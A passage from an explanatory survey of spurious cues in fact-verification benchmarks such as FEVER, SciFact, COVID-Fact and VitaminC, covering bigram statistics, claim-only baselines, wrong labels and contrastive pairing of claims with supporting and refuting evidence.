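Here *p*(*l* | *w*) is the share of the bigram's occurrences in claims with the label, and *p*(*l*) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is zero when the two are equal and grows as the bigram becomes more typical of the label. The other factor, *p*(*w*, *l*), is the number of times the bigram occurs with that label divided by the total number of bigram occurrences in the data, so it moves rare bigrams down the list.

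These are six of the ten bigrams with the highest LMI for *refuted* in FEVER's training set, with LMI in millionths:

| Bigram | LMI, training | Share refuted, training | LMI, development | Share refuted, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 1,038 | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 743 | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 243 | 68% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 220 | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 350 | 82% |
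| to be | 438 | 50% | 454 | 65% |
| *All claims* | | *20.5%* | | *33.3%* |

The value for "did not" is therefore 0.001478. It is small because the formula divides by more than a million bigram occurrences. It corresponds to roughly 1,000 claims, or 3% to 4% of the refuted claims in the training set. Although "did not" is the top cue on the list, it appears in too few refuted claims to explain much of the 61.7% by itself.

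"Did not" ranks above "yet to" because it is more common, although a smaller share of its uses are in refuted claims. Half of the training claims containing "to be" are refuted, more than twice the 20.5% rate for all training claims. Its ranking may be due to phrases like "refused to be".

The shares are mostly higher in the development set because refuted claims are more common there, so they don't show that the cues are stronger. In training, "did not" multiplies the odds that a claim is refuted by about 19. Applying the same multiplier to the development set gives a share of 90%, which is what Schuster and colleagues found. For "does not", the same calculation gives 87%, but the actual share is 68%, so that cue is weaker in the development set than in training.

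The other two labels have cues too, though weaker ones. In training, 90% of claims containing "least one", as in "at least one", are supported, compared with 55% of all claims. This may come from the instruction to make claims more general, since "won at least one award" is a natural way to generalize "won an Oscar". The top bigrams for *not enough information* include "wyatt earp", "will ferrell" and "tim rice". None of these names occurs in the development set, because FEVER's splits have no pages in common. They rank highly only because of which pages the annotators happened to draw, and deleting them would not make the benchmark harder.

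Schuster and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 bigrams with the highest LMI for each label. They estimated that 34.3% of the refuted claims in the development set were potentially biased because they contained a bigram from the *refuted* list. The corresponding figures were 32.8% for supported claims and 16.2% for claims without enough information.

### Telling a cue from chance

LMI ranks bigrams but has no natural cutoff. Gardner and colleagues used a standard statistical test for this purpose. For a word that occurs *n* times, it compares the share of occurrences with a given label, *p̂*, to the share expected if the word carried no information, *p*₀:

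*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation. *p*₀ is 0.5 for a benchmark with two equally common labels and 1/3 for one with three.

In the earlier example of a balanced benchmark with 1,000 claims, 150 of the 165 negated claims were refuted, so *p̂* is 0.909. The standard error is 0.039, so *z* is 0.409 / 0.039, or about 10.5. A deviation this large is practically impossible by chance.

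A builder who tests thousands of words should expect some to look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues corrected for this by dividing their significance level, 0.01, by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold for *z* to about 5. In a small benchmark, a threshold this strict can miss real cues. With two balanced labels, *z* cannot exceed the square root of *n*, so a word that occurs 20 times cannot reach 5 even if every occurrence is in a refuted claim. A builder who already suspects specific cues, such as "not" or "failed to", would do better to test that short list separately with a lower threshold.

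The choice of *p*₀ also matters. FEVER's training labels are unbalanced, so the natural choice for *refuted* is 0.205. Using 0.5 instead would give "to be" a *z* of zero, since half of its occurrences are in refuted claims. With 0.205, 100 occurrences at that rate would give a *z* of about 7.

A high *z* means that a cue is real, but the cue may still add little accuracy. If *a* refuted and *b* supported claims contain a word, and the two labels are equally common, then *z* is (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*). The accuracy that a model can gain from the word is still (*a* − *b*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of claims in the whole benchmark. In the 1,000-claim example, the negations have a *z* of 10.5 and can add 13.5 points of accuracy. If a word occurs in 10,000 of a benchmark's 100,000 claims, and 55% of those 10,000 are refuted, its *z* is almost the same but it can add only one point. It's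 best to report both *z* and the accuracy gain.

Neither LMI nor the *z*-test detects combinations of words that are spread across a claim, such as the pairing of verb and negation in the Welsh temperature claims. Testing every pair of words is impractical because 28,000 words form 392 million pairs, most of them too rare to test. A claim-only model can learn such combinations without anyone listing them, so a benchmark that passes both word-count tests still needs a claim-only test.

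Gardner and colleagues also checked whether a model learns the cues that the test identifies. They gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, and for each label compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The high-*z* words raised the model's probability for the label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had evidently learned the associations, but a model may behave differently when given a full sentence and evidence.

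### Keeping the claim and changing the evidence

To find out whether a model with evidence still relies on the claim, Schuster and colleagues built the Symmetric Test Set. They started from an ordinary FEVER claim with its evidence. They then wrote a new claim and new evidence that contradicted the originals but had the same relation to each other. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four items:

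| | Original evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | New evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| **Original claim:** Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Refuted | Supported |
| **New claim:** Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Supported | Refuted |

Each row is a contrastive pair, meaning two items with the same claim, different evidence and opposite labels. A model that ignores the evidence gives both items in a row the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. Similarly, a model that ignores the claim gets exactly one item right in each column. Either model scores 50% on the full set, whatever cues it uses.

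The team built 956 items from 239 original ones. Two people labeled a random sample of 285 and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of any model's errors.

They then tested three models trained on FEVER claims with evidence. The results below cover only supported and refuted claims, so they aren't comparable with the three-label scores above.

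| Model | FEVER development set | New symmetric items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 points |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 points |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 points |

Other runs of BERT gave similar results. Schuster and colleagues later trained it five times with different random seeds and averaged 57.5% on the new items. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, found a drop from 86.0% to 56.5%, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a drop from 85.6% to 55.1%.

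The models were using the evidence some of the time. They scored 56% to 59%, which is little better than a coin toss but well above the 33% expected from a model that ignores the evidence and labels the original items correctly. The dividing line is 33% rather than 50% because the scores in the table leave out the original items, so three items remain from each group of four. Such a model gets the original claim wrong when the evidence changes, and it gets one of the two items with the new claim right, for a total of one out of three.

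A much weaker model, TinyBERT, came closer to that floor. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, this very small version of BERT scored 69.4% on the development set but only 43.1% on the symmetric test. If the test contained only new items, one would expect a model that relies heavily on the claim to score below 50%.

Scores on different versions of the test set are not interchangeable. Schuster and colleagues later released a larger version, with 708 development items and 712 test items. Both numbers are divisible by four, which suggests this version includes the original items. If so, a claim-only model would score 50% on it rather than 33%. This may be why Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, report a higher score of 63.1% for ordinary BERT.

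### Other explanations for the drop

Schuster and colleagues conjecture that the models did worse because they had learned biases from the training data that also help on the development set but not on the new items. Their test design allows other explanations.

The 239 original items were all selected from those that NSMN had labeled correctly. This favors items on which the cue agrees with the label, and changing the evidence then makes the cue misleading. If a claim-only rule is right on a share *s* of the original items, it scores (2 − *s*) / 3 on the new ones. That is 39% if *s* is 81.8%, NSMN's accuracy on the development set, and 33% if *s* is 100%. So the selection could lower the score of a model that ignored evidence by about 6 points, and that of a model that sometimes used it by less, which is too little to explain a drop of 23 points.

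If the 717 new items were independent, the margin of error on each score would be about 4 points either way. Because items in the same group share sentences, the true margin may be as large as 6. The drops in score are far larger than that, so the small size of the test set does not affect the main result. The differences between the three models are well within the margin of error.

The invented evidence is a more serious problem. Magic Johnson did play for the Lakers, so a model that has stored this fact may reject evidence that puts him on the Giants. The error would then come from stored knowledge rather than the wording of the claim. BERT had the largest drop, which fits this explanation. But ESIM, which started with only GloVe vectors and had stored far fewer facts, dropped nearly as much. Stored facts therefore probably account for only a small part of the drop.

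Invented evidence may also be harder for models to process. To contradict a sentence placing Aristotle in Athens, the team wrote that he "missed the opportunity to join Plato's Academy" and "never visited the place". The opening sentences of Wikipedia articles seldom describe what somebody didn't do, so FEVER-trained models had probably seen little evidence like this. A model that doesn't rely on cues in the claim could still fail here because it handles negated evidence badly.

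Separate scores for each combination would help distinguish these explanations. The new claim with the original evidence is the most informative combination, because its evidence is a real Wikipedia sentence. If accuracy fell as much on this combination as on the others, neither invented facts nor unusual evidence could be the cause. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* gives only a combined figure. Anyone who builds a similar test should report all four scores.

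Negation probably explains less of the drop than the list of bigrams suggests. Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, examined 316 claims from the symmetric data and found explicit negation words in only 22 (7%). In most pairs, the claims differed by a noun or a date, such as "founded in 1971" and "founded in 1991". Mistakes on 7% of claims can't produce a drop of more than 20 points, so the models must also have relied on other cues, stored facts, or rough matching between claim and evidence. Rough matching would fail badly on this test because a claim and its evidence often share most of their words whether the label is *supported* or *refuted*.

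The drop is therefore strong evidence that these models didn't use evidence reliably, but weak evidence that negation was the reason. Such a large drop wasn't inevitable. Srikanth and Rudinger also chose items that a simpler model had got right, yet RoBERTa mostly handled the SNLI premises they rewrote. The two results don't conflict, because Srikanth and Rudinger used a different task and a stronger model.

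They tested the rewritten SNLI items with a simple model that looks only at short word sequences, a control that benchmark builders can copy. The model scored 16%, which showed that the editors had not accidentally introduced new phrases that gave away the right answer. If a model this simple does well on edited items, the editing has probably left cues of its own.

### Practical limits of the evidence test

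Paired claims can distort a later claim-only test. Konior and colleagues trained classifiers on the symmetric claims without evidence, using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random item of one label above a random item of the other. Chance is 0.5, but two standard classifiers scored 0.36 and 0.33 on claims that had a near-identical counterpart with the opposite label.

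This happens because random folds separate twins four times out of five. The classifier learns that "founded in 1971" is supported, then wrongly gives the same label to "founded in 1991" in the test set. On the 88 claims for which Konior and colleagues found no twin, the same classifiers scored about 0.60. The two effects partly cancelled out, so the overall scores of 0.43 and 0.40 did not reveal that some claims still carried information about their labels. A builder can avoid this by keeping twins in the same fold.

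Writing symmetric items is also expensive. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* describes the work as entirely manual and rules out a symmetric training set because of the cost. A cheaper option is to sort existing items by whether the cue agrees with the label, as Jeon and colleagues do to follow what models learn during training. Refuted claims with "did not" go in the agreeing group, and supported claims with "did not" go in the conflicting group. If a model that is given the evidence does much worse on the conflicting group, it probably relies on the cue.

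Scoring a model on existing claims whose labels conflict with the cue requires no new writing and keeps the evidence real, but there are few such claims when the cue is strong. FEVER's development set probably contains fewer than twenty claims that include "did not" and aren't refuted, too few for a reliable score. Pooling many cues makes the group larger, though the added cues are weaker. The conflicting claims may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue, since recognizing that a negated claim is supported requires a model to match it to evidence that is usually phrased positively. Changing the evidence while keeping the claim's wording fixed avoids this problem.

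## Scientific claims: written negations, automatic word swaps and wrong labels

Edits subtler than inserting "not" can leave weaker cues, but they are more likely to produce wrong labels. Such mistakes are hard to notice in scientific claims, because it can take an expert to tell whether one finding rules out another. SciFact and COVID-Fact both tried to avoid obvious negations. SciFact had people write the false claims and check the labels, while COVID-Fact automated the writing and ended up with many doubtful labels.

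### Negations written by an expert

Wadden and colleagues had an expert in natural language processing write SciFact's negations. The expert avoided obvious keywords such as "not" and skipped any claim that could not be negated without one. Most of the edits change the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia".

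Annotators read each claim next to the abstract of the cited article and chose one of the three labels, and nobody labeled a claim they had written. If a negated claim didn't contradict the abstract, the annotator could choose *not enough information*, so a failed edit meant one fewer refuted claim but not necessarily a wrong label. In a check on 232 claim-abstract pairs, a second round of labels agreed with the first at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The data set has 556 supported claims, 337 refuted ones and 516 without enough information.

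Skipping the awkward claims may have introduced another cue. A claim that something "increases", "protects" or "inhibits" is easy to reverse without "not", while a claim that a protein is present in a certain tissue is harder. If the expert mostly negated claims with verbs like these, such verbs will be more common in refuted claims than in supported ones. Nobody has published a word count for SciFact that would settle this.

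### Two readings of the claim-only result

Wadden and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SciFact's claims without the abstracts. It scored 44.5% on the development set, compared with 75.7% for the same model with evidence. They took this as some reassurance that the negations had not introduced obvious artifacts.

Two years later, *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (Wright, Wadden and colleagues, 2022) concluded that SciFact's claims probably do contain artifacts. Its claim-only model, also trained on SciFact, scored well above both random guessing and always giving the most common label. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* repeats the finding. Several of SciFact's creators worked on the 2022 paper.

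The two results may be closer than they sound. Of the 300 claims in the development set, 124 are supported, so always answering "supported" gives an accuracy of about 41%, and the claim-only model's 44.5% is barely better. But Wright and colleagues used macro-F1 for their main experiments, which averages the scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Always answering "supported" earns a macro-F1 of only about 20%, and random guessing about 33%. A claim-only model with an accuracy of 44.5% could easily have a macro-F1 of around 40%. If they used macro-F1 for the claim-only test too, the same model could look poor on accuracy in one paper and well above the baselines on macro-F1 in the other.

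Accuracy on three labels also hides cues in this data set. Whether there is enough information to judge a claim depends on which abstract the citing author happened to cite, so the claim's wording may reveal little about that label. A claim-only model that recognized every refuted claim and called all the others supported would have a perfect cue for falsehood, yet it would label only 188 of the 300 claims correctly, or 63%. A cue that identified half of the refuted claims would bring accuracy to 52%. With 300 claims, the margin of error on 44.5% is nearly 6 points either way, so the score rules out a strong cue but not a modest one. Builders of three-label data sets should also report a claim-only score on the supported and refuted claims alone.

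SciFact's training set has only 173 refuted claims, so a phrase that occurs in 5% of them occurs about nine times, which may be too few for a model to learn from. FEVER's has about 170 times as many. A low claim-only score on a small benchmark therefore does not rule out the same editing habits found in a large one.

A score above chance does not prove artifacts exist either, since a model may have learned some of the science in pretraining, as Wright and colleagues point out.

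SciFact also has a shortcut that claim-only tests can't detect. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) gives models only the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. Claims without enough information have no such sentences, so a model can label 24% of the examples by checking whether the evidence field is empty. Wadden and colleagues partly avoided this by filling the field with the sentences from the abstract that were most similar to the claim, but they left it empty about half the time during training. That may be one reason their model did better with the abstract alone (53.3%) than with the claim alone. Careful wording of the claims can't fix this, but giving the model the whole abstract for every claim removes the empty fields.

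### Swapping medical concepts with KBIN

Hand-written negations are expensive, so Wright and colleagues developed an automatic method called KBIN (knowledge base informed negations). It uses UMLS, a large database of medical concepts and their names, and works in five steps:

1. Find the entities in a claim and match them to concepts in UMLS.
2. Collect related concepts for each entity, using vectors learned from medical documents to judge how close two concepts are.
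3. Make new versions of the claim by replacing the entity with each related concept's standard name and aliases.
4. For each related concept, keep the version with the lowest perplexity under the language model GPT-2, which should be the most fluent one.
5. From the remaining versions, choose the one that an NLI model rates as most likely to contradict the original.

UMLS includes some relations as well as things, so KBIN can replace verbs. In "Tonic signaling from the SCFV prevents constitutive stimulation", it replaced "prevents" with "accelerates", which cleanly reverses the claim without a negation word. The swaps can also go wrong, as when KBIN changed "kills viable cells", in a claim about a gene's activation, to "mediate viable cells".

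KBIN produced the false claims in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a claim-only model trained on generated claims scored close to chance on SciFact. Wright and colleagues took this as a sign that the generated claims lack the bias in SciFact's training data, but noted that a shift in domain could also explain the score.

A general shift in domain doesn't seem large enough to explain the result. When Wright and colleagues trained a model on the generated claims with evidence, it reached a macro-F1 of 70.9% on SciFact, compared with 77.7% for a model trained on SciFact itself. So training on the generated claims did carry over when the model was given evidence. This argument has limits, because a model trained only on FEVER reached 67.8% once the team had adjusted how readily it answered "not enough information".

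The larger problem is that the test measures only whether two data sets share cues. KBIN's claims could be full of cues that hand-written negations never contain, such as broken grammar or an oddly formal medical term, and a model that relied on them would still score near chance on SciFact. The direct test is to train a model on some of the generated claims and test it on others from the same source. Until someone runs that test, the result supports only the conclusion that KBIN doesn't reproduce SciFact's cues.

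The design of the generated data does reduce cues for one label, "not enough information". For this label, the team paired generated claims and KBIN negations with the abstract of the citing article instead of the cited one. These claims look just like those under the other two labels, so a claim-only model can't learn to recognize them.

Annotators who compared 100 of KBIN's negations with the original claims found 93 fluent, but judged only 15 of those definitely false given the original. Another 75 might have been true, and three were definitely true. Replacing an entity with a random one of the same type produced only one definitely false claim in 100. Wright and colleagues reasonably present KBIN as an improvement, but about five out of six of the fluent "refuted" claims in this sample didn't contradict the claim they came from. This could also explain the near-random score, because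 a model has little chance to learn what false claims look like if most of the claims labeled *refuted* are merely different from the truth.

### How COVID-Fact's builders automated the whole process

Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) took the true claims in *COVID-Fact* from post titles on r/COVID19, a moderated Reddit forum where every post must link to a source. They filtered 22,646 posts down to 1,407 well-formed claims from trustworthy sources and found usable evidence for 1,296. They then used three language models to make false versions.

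Saakyan and colleagues used the first model, BERT, to choose which words to replace. They trained it to predict whether SciFact claims were supported or refuted, then picked the words with the highest attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's computation. They also asked crowd workers to pick one word in each of 150 claims whose replacement could reverse the claim. The model's top three words included 68% of the workers' choices, compared with 54% for an ordinary keyword extractor.

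COVID-Fact describes this BERT classifier as receiving only the claims, which makes it a claim-only model. It learned to give weight to words that help predict a SciFact label without evidence. Many of these were also words that people would change, so this didn't make them bad choices. But if SciFact contains artifacts, some may have influenced which words changed in COVID-Fact.

The second model was a masked language model, which predicts what belongs in a blank. Saakyan and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa with extra training on coronavirus papers and generated 10 to 30 candidates for each claim. They preferred this to an antonym dictionary because many nouns have no antonym and the right replacement can depend on the field. In a report on a clinical trial, for example, replacing "humans" with "mice" can make a claim false.

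The third model, an NLI model, scored how strongly each candidate contradicted the original, from 0 to 1. Saakyan and colleagues kept up to three candidates per claim with scores above 0.9. To choose that threshold, they had crowd workers judge five candidates for each of 150 claims. At 0.9, the filter's precision was 76%, meaning that the workers judged 76% of the candidates it kept to be contradictions. At 0.995, precision rose to 93%, but the filter rejected many more good candidates, so the researchers chose 0.9 to avoid shrinking the data set too much.

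Some of the automatic word swaps reverse the original claim. For example, "Closed environments facilitate secondary transmission of coronavirus disease 2019" became a claim that they "prevent" it. Other swaps don't contradict the original. In a claim about Pfizer's vaccine, "rare allergic reactions" became "systemic allergic reactions", but an allergic reaction can be both rare and systemic.

Saakyan and colleagues did not check the final labels of the false claims. They had crowd workers select the sentences that supported each true claim, and assumed that the same sentences would refute its edited versions. Unlike SciFact, COVID-Fact has only two labels, so every edited claim that passed the filter was labelled as refuted.

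### A claim-only score at the baseline

The finished data set contains 2,790 refuted claims and 1,296 supported ones, so a model that always answers "refuted" is right 68% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues tested RoBERTa after training it on several data sets. These are the accuracies on COVID-Fact's 404 test claims:

| Training data | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Claim and evidence | 48.3% |
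| SciFact | Claim and evidence | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | Claim and evidence | 61.3% |
| COVID-Fact | Claim | 67.5% |
| None (always "refuted") | None | 67.8% |
| COVID-Fact | Claim and evidence | 83.5% |

They concluded that the claim-only model had not learned a spurious link between claims and labels, because its macro-F1 was only 40.0%. Always answering "refuted" gives almost the same score, 40.4%, so the model was evidently giving the same answer to nearly every claim.

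A model that always predicts the most common label may have had no pattern to learn, or its training may have failed. Large pretrained models sometimes fail this way when the training set is small and unbalanced. To tell the two apart, a builder can retrain with several random seeds, balance the labels, and try a simple word-count classifier, which is much less likely to fail this way.

There is some reason to suspect that the training failed. When Saakyan and colleagues gave the full model a single automatically retrieved sentence instead of the evidence selected by people, its accuracy fell only from 83.5% to 83.2%, even though the retrieved sentence was one of the selected ones for only 30% of the claims. The other retrieved sentences may have been relevant too, so this doesn't prove that the model could do without evidence. But it makes it surprising that accuracy was no better than the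 baseline when the evidence was removed completely.

### How many of the refuted claims are really refuted

In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) examined COVID-Fact while preparing data for a new verification model. They found that COVID-Fact's editing process produced a claim that the evidence actually refuted "roughly a third of the time". Most of the other claims were ungrammatical or paired with irrelevant evidence.

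They give three examples. One failed edit changed the name of a drug, "Regn-cov2", to "On-cov2", which doesn't exist. Another changed a claim that immunity "is maintained at 6 months" after infection to say 6 weeks. The new claim follows from the original, so its correct label is *supported*. The successful edit changed "are likely expanded by beta-coronaviruses" to "are not expanded by beta-coronaviruses". Only the edit that added "not" has a correct label, though three examples can't establish a pattern.

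A third is far below the 76% that Saakyan and colleagues measured, probably because they asked workers whether the original claim implied the new one. They note that a swapped noun would count as "not implied", but a claim can fail to follow from another without contradicting it. "WHO takes key action" doesn't follow from "FDA takes key action", and both can be true. If workers' "not implied" answers counted as contradictions, the 76% includes many claims that should have been labeled *not enough information*.

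Wright and colleagues provide another estimate by comparing KBIN with a modified version of COVID-Fact's method, which chose words with the keyword extractor instead of attention weights. They applied this version to a different set of claims.

| Source of the estimate | Question | Share judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Saakyan and colleagues | Does the original claim imply the new one? | 76% |
| *MULTIVERS* | Is the new claim truly refuted? | About a third |
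| Wright and colleagues | Is the new claim definitely false, given the original? | 10% |

These figures are only rough estimates of COVID-Fact's error rate. *MULTIVERS* doesn't give a sample size or say how closely its judges agreed, and the 10% comes from a variant of the method. But the two stricter questions both produced figures much lower than 76%, and they are the right questions for a label that is supposed to mean "the evidence refutes this claim".

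Raising the threshold to 0.995 would probably have removed many wrong labels, but it could also have brought back the cue. This filter, like ClimateViz's, may favor obvious negations, such as the change from "shows positive results" to "shows no results". If so, obvious negations would make up a larger share of the claims that pass a stricter threshold. Nobody has tested this by counting negation words in COVID-Fact at different thresholds, which would take little work.

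### What a high score means when labels are wrong

Wrong labels limit how well an accurate system can score. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *R* the number labeled *refuted*, and *q* the share of those that the evidence really refutes. Assume that the supported labels are all correct, and that a perfect verifier answers "refuted" only when the evidence contradicts the claim. The share of labels it matches is then:

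(*S* + *qR*) / (*S* + *R*)

If *q* is one third, a perfect verifier matches 1,296 supported claims and 930 refuted ones, or 54% of COVID-Fact's 4,086 labels. RoBERTa scored 83.5% after training on COVID-Fact. If the estimate in *MULTIVERS* is about right, RoBERTa must have matched many labels that a perfect verifier would reject. This suggests that the model had learned to recognize traces of the editing, though nobody has tested this directly.

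The more generous estimate, with *q* at 76%, leads to a similar conclusion. A perfect verifier would then match 84% of the labels, so RoBERTa, at 83.5%, would be almost perfect. But Saakyan and colleagues show supported claims that it wrongly called refuted. One was that the virus is "not detectable" in a certain bodily fluid, and its evidence was that all 10 patients had tested negative.

The results of models trained on other data sets also fit this explanation. These models had learned to verify claims or recognize contradictions without seeing any of COVID-Fact's edits, and they scored between 48% and 61%, on either side of the 54% limit. Unfamiliar vocabulary could also have lowered their scores, as Saakyan and colleagues suggest.

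The calculation's weak point is its assumption about how a perfect verifier would answer. With only two labels available, a sensible system might answer "refuted" whenever the evidence fails to support a claim. It would then match the label for "On-cov2", since no evidence supports a claim about a drug that doesn't exist. Such a system could score well above 54% without using any traces of editing in the claim's wording, but its score would still not measure how well it recognizes refutation.

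Editing can also leave a trace that a model can detect only by comparing the claim with the evidence. The true claim and its edited version both come with evidence sentences chosen to match the true one, so one word or phrase in the edited version no longer fits. A model could learn to answer "refuted" whenever it finds a mismatch like this, whether or not the new word contradicts the old one. This would explain how RoBERTa could score well with evidence but only at the baseline without it, even if the claim-only training had worked properly.

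Results on SciFact suggest the model learned at least something useful from comparing the two texts. RoBERTa trained on COVID-Fact labeled 80.8% of SciFact's supported and refuted claims correctly, close to the 83.7% it reached after training on SciFact. Always answering "supported" would score about 66%. SciFact's negations were written by hand, so broken grammar and invented drug names would not have helped the model spot them. Looking for a word that doesn't fit would still have helped, because reversing the direction of an effect usually means changing a word or two.

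Models had a harder time learning from COVID-Fact in *MULTIVERS*. *MULTIVERS* used only the claims with evidence from research papers, which left 940 training pairs and 317 test pairs. Always answering "refuted" scores 67.8% on this test set. A model with no earlier training on verification also scored 67.8% after training on 45 claims, and only 69.7% after training on all of them. A model with earlier training on FEVER and scientific text reached 77.3%. If traces of the editing are the main reason for high scores on COVID-Fact, a model apparently needs either more examples or some practice at comparing claims with evidence before it can use those traces.

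Having experts relabel a few hundred of the claims marked "refuted", with *not enough information* as an option, would help separate these explanations. The builder would then score the trained model separately on the claims that are truly refuted and those that are not. A model that recognizes contradiction should answer "refuted" much more often in the first group. If it gives that answer equally often in both groups, it is detecting that somebody changed the claim.

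## Pairing each claim with evidence for and against it

A benchmark builder can pair each claim once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. This makes every cue in the claims uninformative on its own, and the builder doesn't have to identify the cues. "Did not" may still occur in thousands of claims, but half of the examples containing it are labeled supported and half refuted, so the phrase alone doesn't predict the label.

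### Why a claim-only rule can't beat 50%

Suppose each claim in a benchmark appears in two items, one labelled "supported" and the other "refuted". A rule that uses only the claim predicts the same label for both items, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on the benchmark is therefore 50%, whichever label it predicts for each claim.

Random guessing doesn't raise the expected score above 50%. A rule that answers "supported" with probability *p* and "refuted" with probability 1 − *p* averages *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 correct answer out of two per claim, though a single run may score slightly higher by chance. Sometimes answering "not enough information" for these claims lowers the expected score.

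The proof makes no assumption about how the rule works, so it applies equally to a list of giveaway words, a language model that has memorized Wikipedia, and a human expert. Pairing therefore removes the credit for world knowledge as well as for recognizing wording, which careful editing of the claims can't do.

The guarantee weakens as soon as some items lose their partners. If claim *c* appears in *s* supported items and *r* refuted ones, the best a claim-only rule can do is give the more common label, so its highest possible accuracy is

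Σ max(*s*, *r*) / Σ (*s* + *r*)

with both sums running over all the claims. When a share *u* of the items have no partner and the rest are properly paired, this comes to (1 + *u*) / 2. A benchmark in which 10% of the items are unpaired could give a claim-only model 55%.

Removing duplicates can accidentally break up pairs. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) used software that removed training items with duplicate claims. On a paired sample of 16,000 items, it would have kept 7,987, because it treated the second item in every pair as a copy of the first. After they changed it to compare the labels as well, it kept 15,952. The same mistake in a test set would bring back every cue that the pairing had disabled.

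### Crossing two claims with two pieces of evidence

Pairing can also move the cue into the evidence. Suppose a dataset builder takes the supporting sentences from Wikipedia and has writers invent the refuting ones, and the writers often use "never". A model that reads only the evidence could label many items by recognizing the invented sentences, while a claim-only model would still score 50%.

The Symmetric Test Set pairs each of two opposed claims with each of two opposed pieces of evidence. Every claim and every piece of evidence then appears once with each label, so neither a claim-only rule nor an evidence-only rule can beat 50% accuracy.

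The argument extends to any rule whose input is the same for both items in a pair, whether that input is the claim, its length, the topic of the evidence or the number of words the claim and evidence share.

### VitaminC

The main weakness of the Symmetric Test Set is its invented evidence. VitaminC, a much larger data set released in 2021, mostly avoids this problem by drawing on Wikipedia's edit history.

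When an editor corrects or updates a fact on Wikipedia, the revision history keeps the sentence as it stood before and after. For each such revision, annotators wrote two opposed claims, one that fits the old sentence and one that fits the new. Pairing each claim with each sentence gives four items, all with evidence written for Wikipedia. Sometimes the second sentence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so VitaminC also has a *not enough information* label. The proof still holds, since it requires only that the two labels differ.

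Aarnes and Setty count 488,904 items in VitaminC. A third of them (163,180) come from synthetic revisions, which annotators wrote using material from FEVER. Editors revise some kinds of fact far more often than others, and about 47% of the real revisions change a number. The synthetic revisions extend the design to claims about facts that seldom need updating, but they also reintroduce invented evidence.

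On the real part of VitaminC, a claim-only model scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported". On COVID-Fact, a claim-only score at the baseline could mean either that the data had no cues or that the training had failed. When every claim is paired with evidence for and against it, no claim-only model can beat the baseline, so a baseline score doesn't raise that question.

The VitaminC paper also reports results for a model that did receive evidence, ALBERT-base, a small version of ALBERT. When trained on FEVER, the model changed its verdict between the two items in only 56% of contrastive pairs. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the figure to 86%.

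These percentages limit accuracy. If a model changes its verdict on a share *f* of the pairs, it can get at most both items right in those pairs and one right in each of the others, for an accuracy of (1 + *f*) / 2. The FEVER-trained model could therefore have scored at most 78% on these items, and the model with both kinds of training at most 93%. Part of the improvement probably came from training on the same kind of item. The 56% also doesn't show why the first model gave the same verdict twice in the other pairs. It may have relied on the claim alone, or it may have read both sentences and missed a small difference between them.

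### Higher scores on the Symmetric Test Set

Larger models trained on FEVER alone have done much better on the Symmetric Test Set than the models of 2019. ALBERT-xlarge reached 87%, compared with 58.3% for BERT in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. *ProoFVer* (2021) describes a FEVER-trained system that writes a logical proof for each verdict. The system scored 81.7%, and the next best model, CorefBERT, scored 68.5%.

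The test items probably differ, though. BERT's 58.3% covers only the items with a new claim or new evidence. *ProoFVer* also reports results after training on the development set of the larger version that Schuster and colleagues released later, so the 87% probably comes from that version too.

The later version is an easier test if it includes the original item in each group of four, as its size suggests. BERT would have scored between 86% and 100% on the original items, and so between 65% and 69% on complete groups. CorefBERT's 68.5% may therefore be no improvement on the 2019 BERT model.

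The same arithmetic can't account for ALBERT-xlarge's result. Even if it labeled every original item correctly, it needed about 83% on the added ones to score 87% overall, and that is about 25 points above BERT. The added items could be easier for some other reason, but a gap this large suggests that much of BERT's failure was due to the model itself. Both models were exposed to the same cues in FEVER's training data, and ALBERT-xlarge evidently relied on them much less.

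### The same repair for arguments

Niven and Kao also used pairing to repair the argument-comprehension task, in which a model picks the right one of two assumptions. They added a copy of each item with the conclusion negated, and BERT's accuracy fell to near chance.

The repair took little work because the task's builders had written each wrong assumption so that, combined with the reason, it leads to the opposite conclusion. For example, people can choose another search engine, but if all the others redirect to Google, then Google is a harmful monopoly. Negating the conclusion therefore makes the wrong assumption right, and nobody has to find new evidence or judge new labels. For the few conclusions whose negation wasn't already in the data, a native speaker wrote one.

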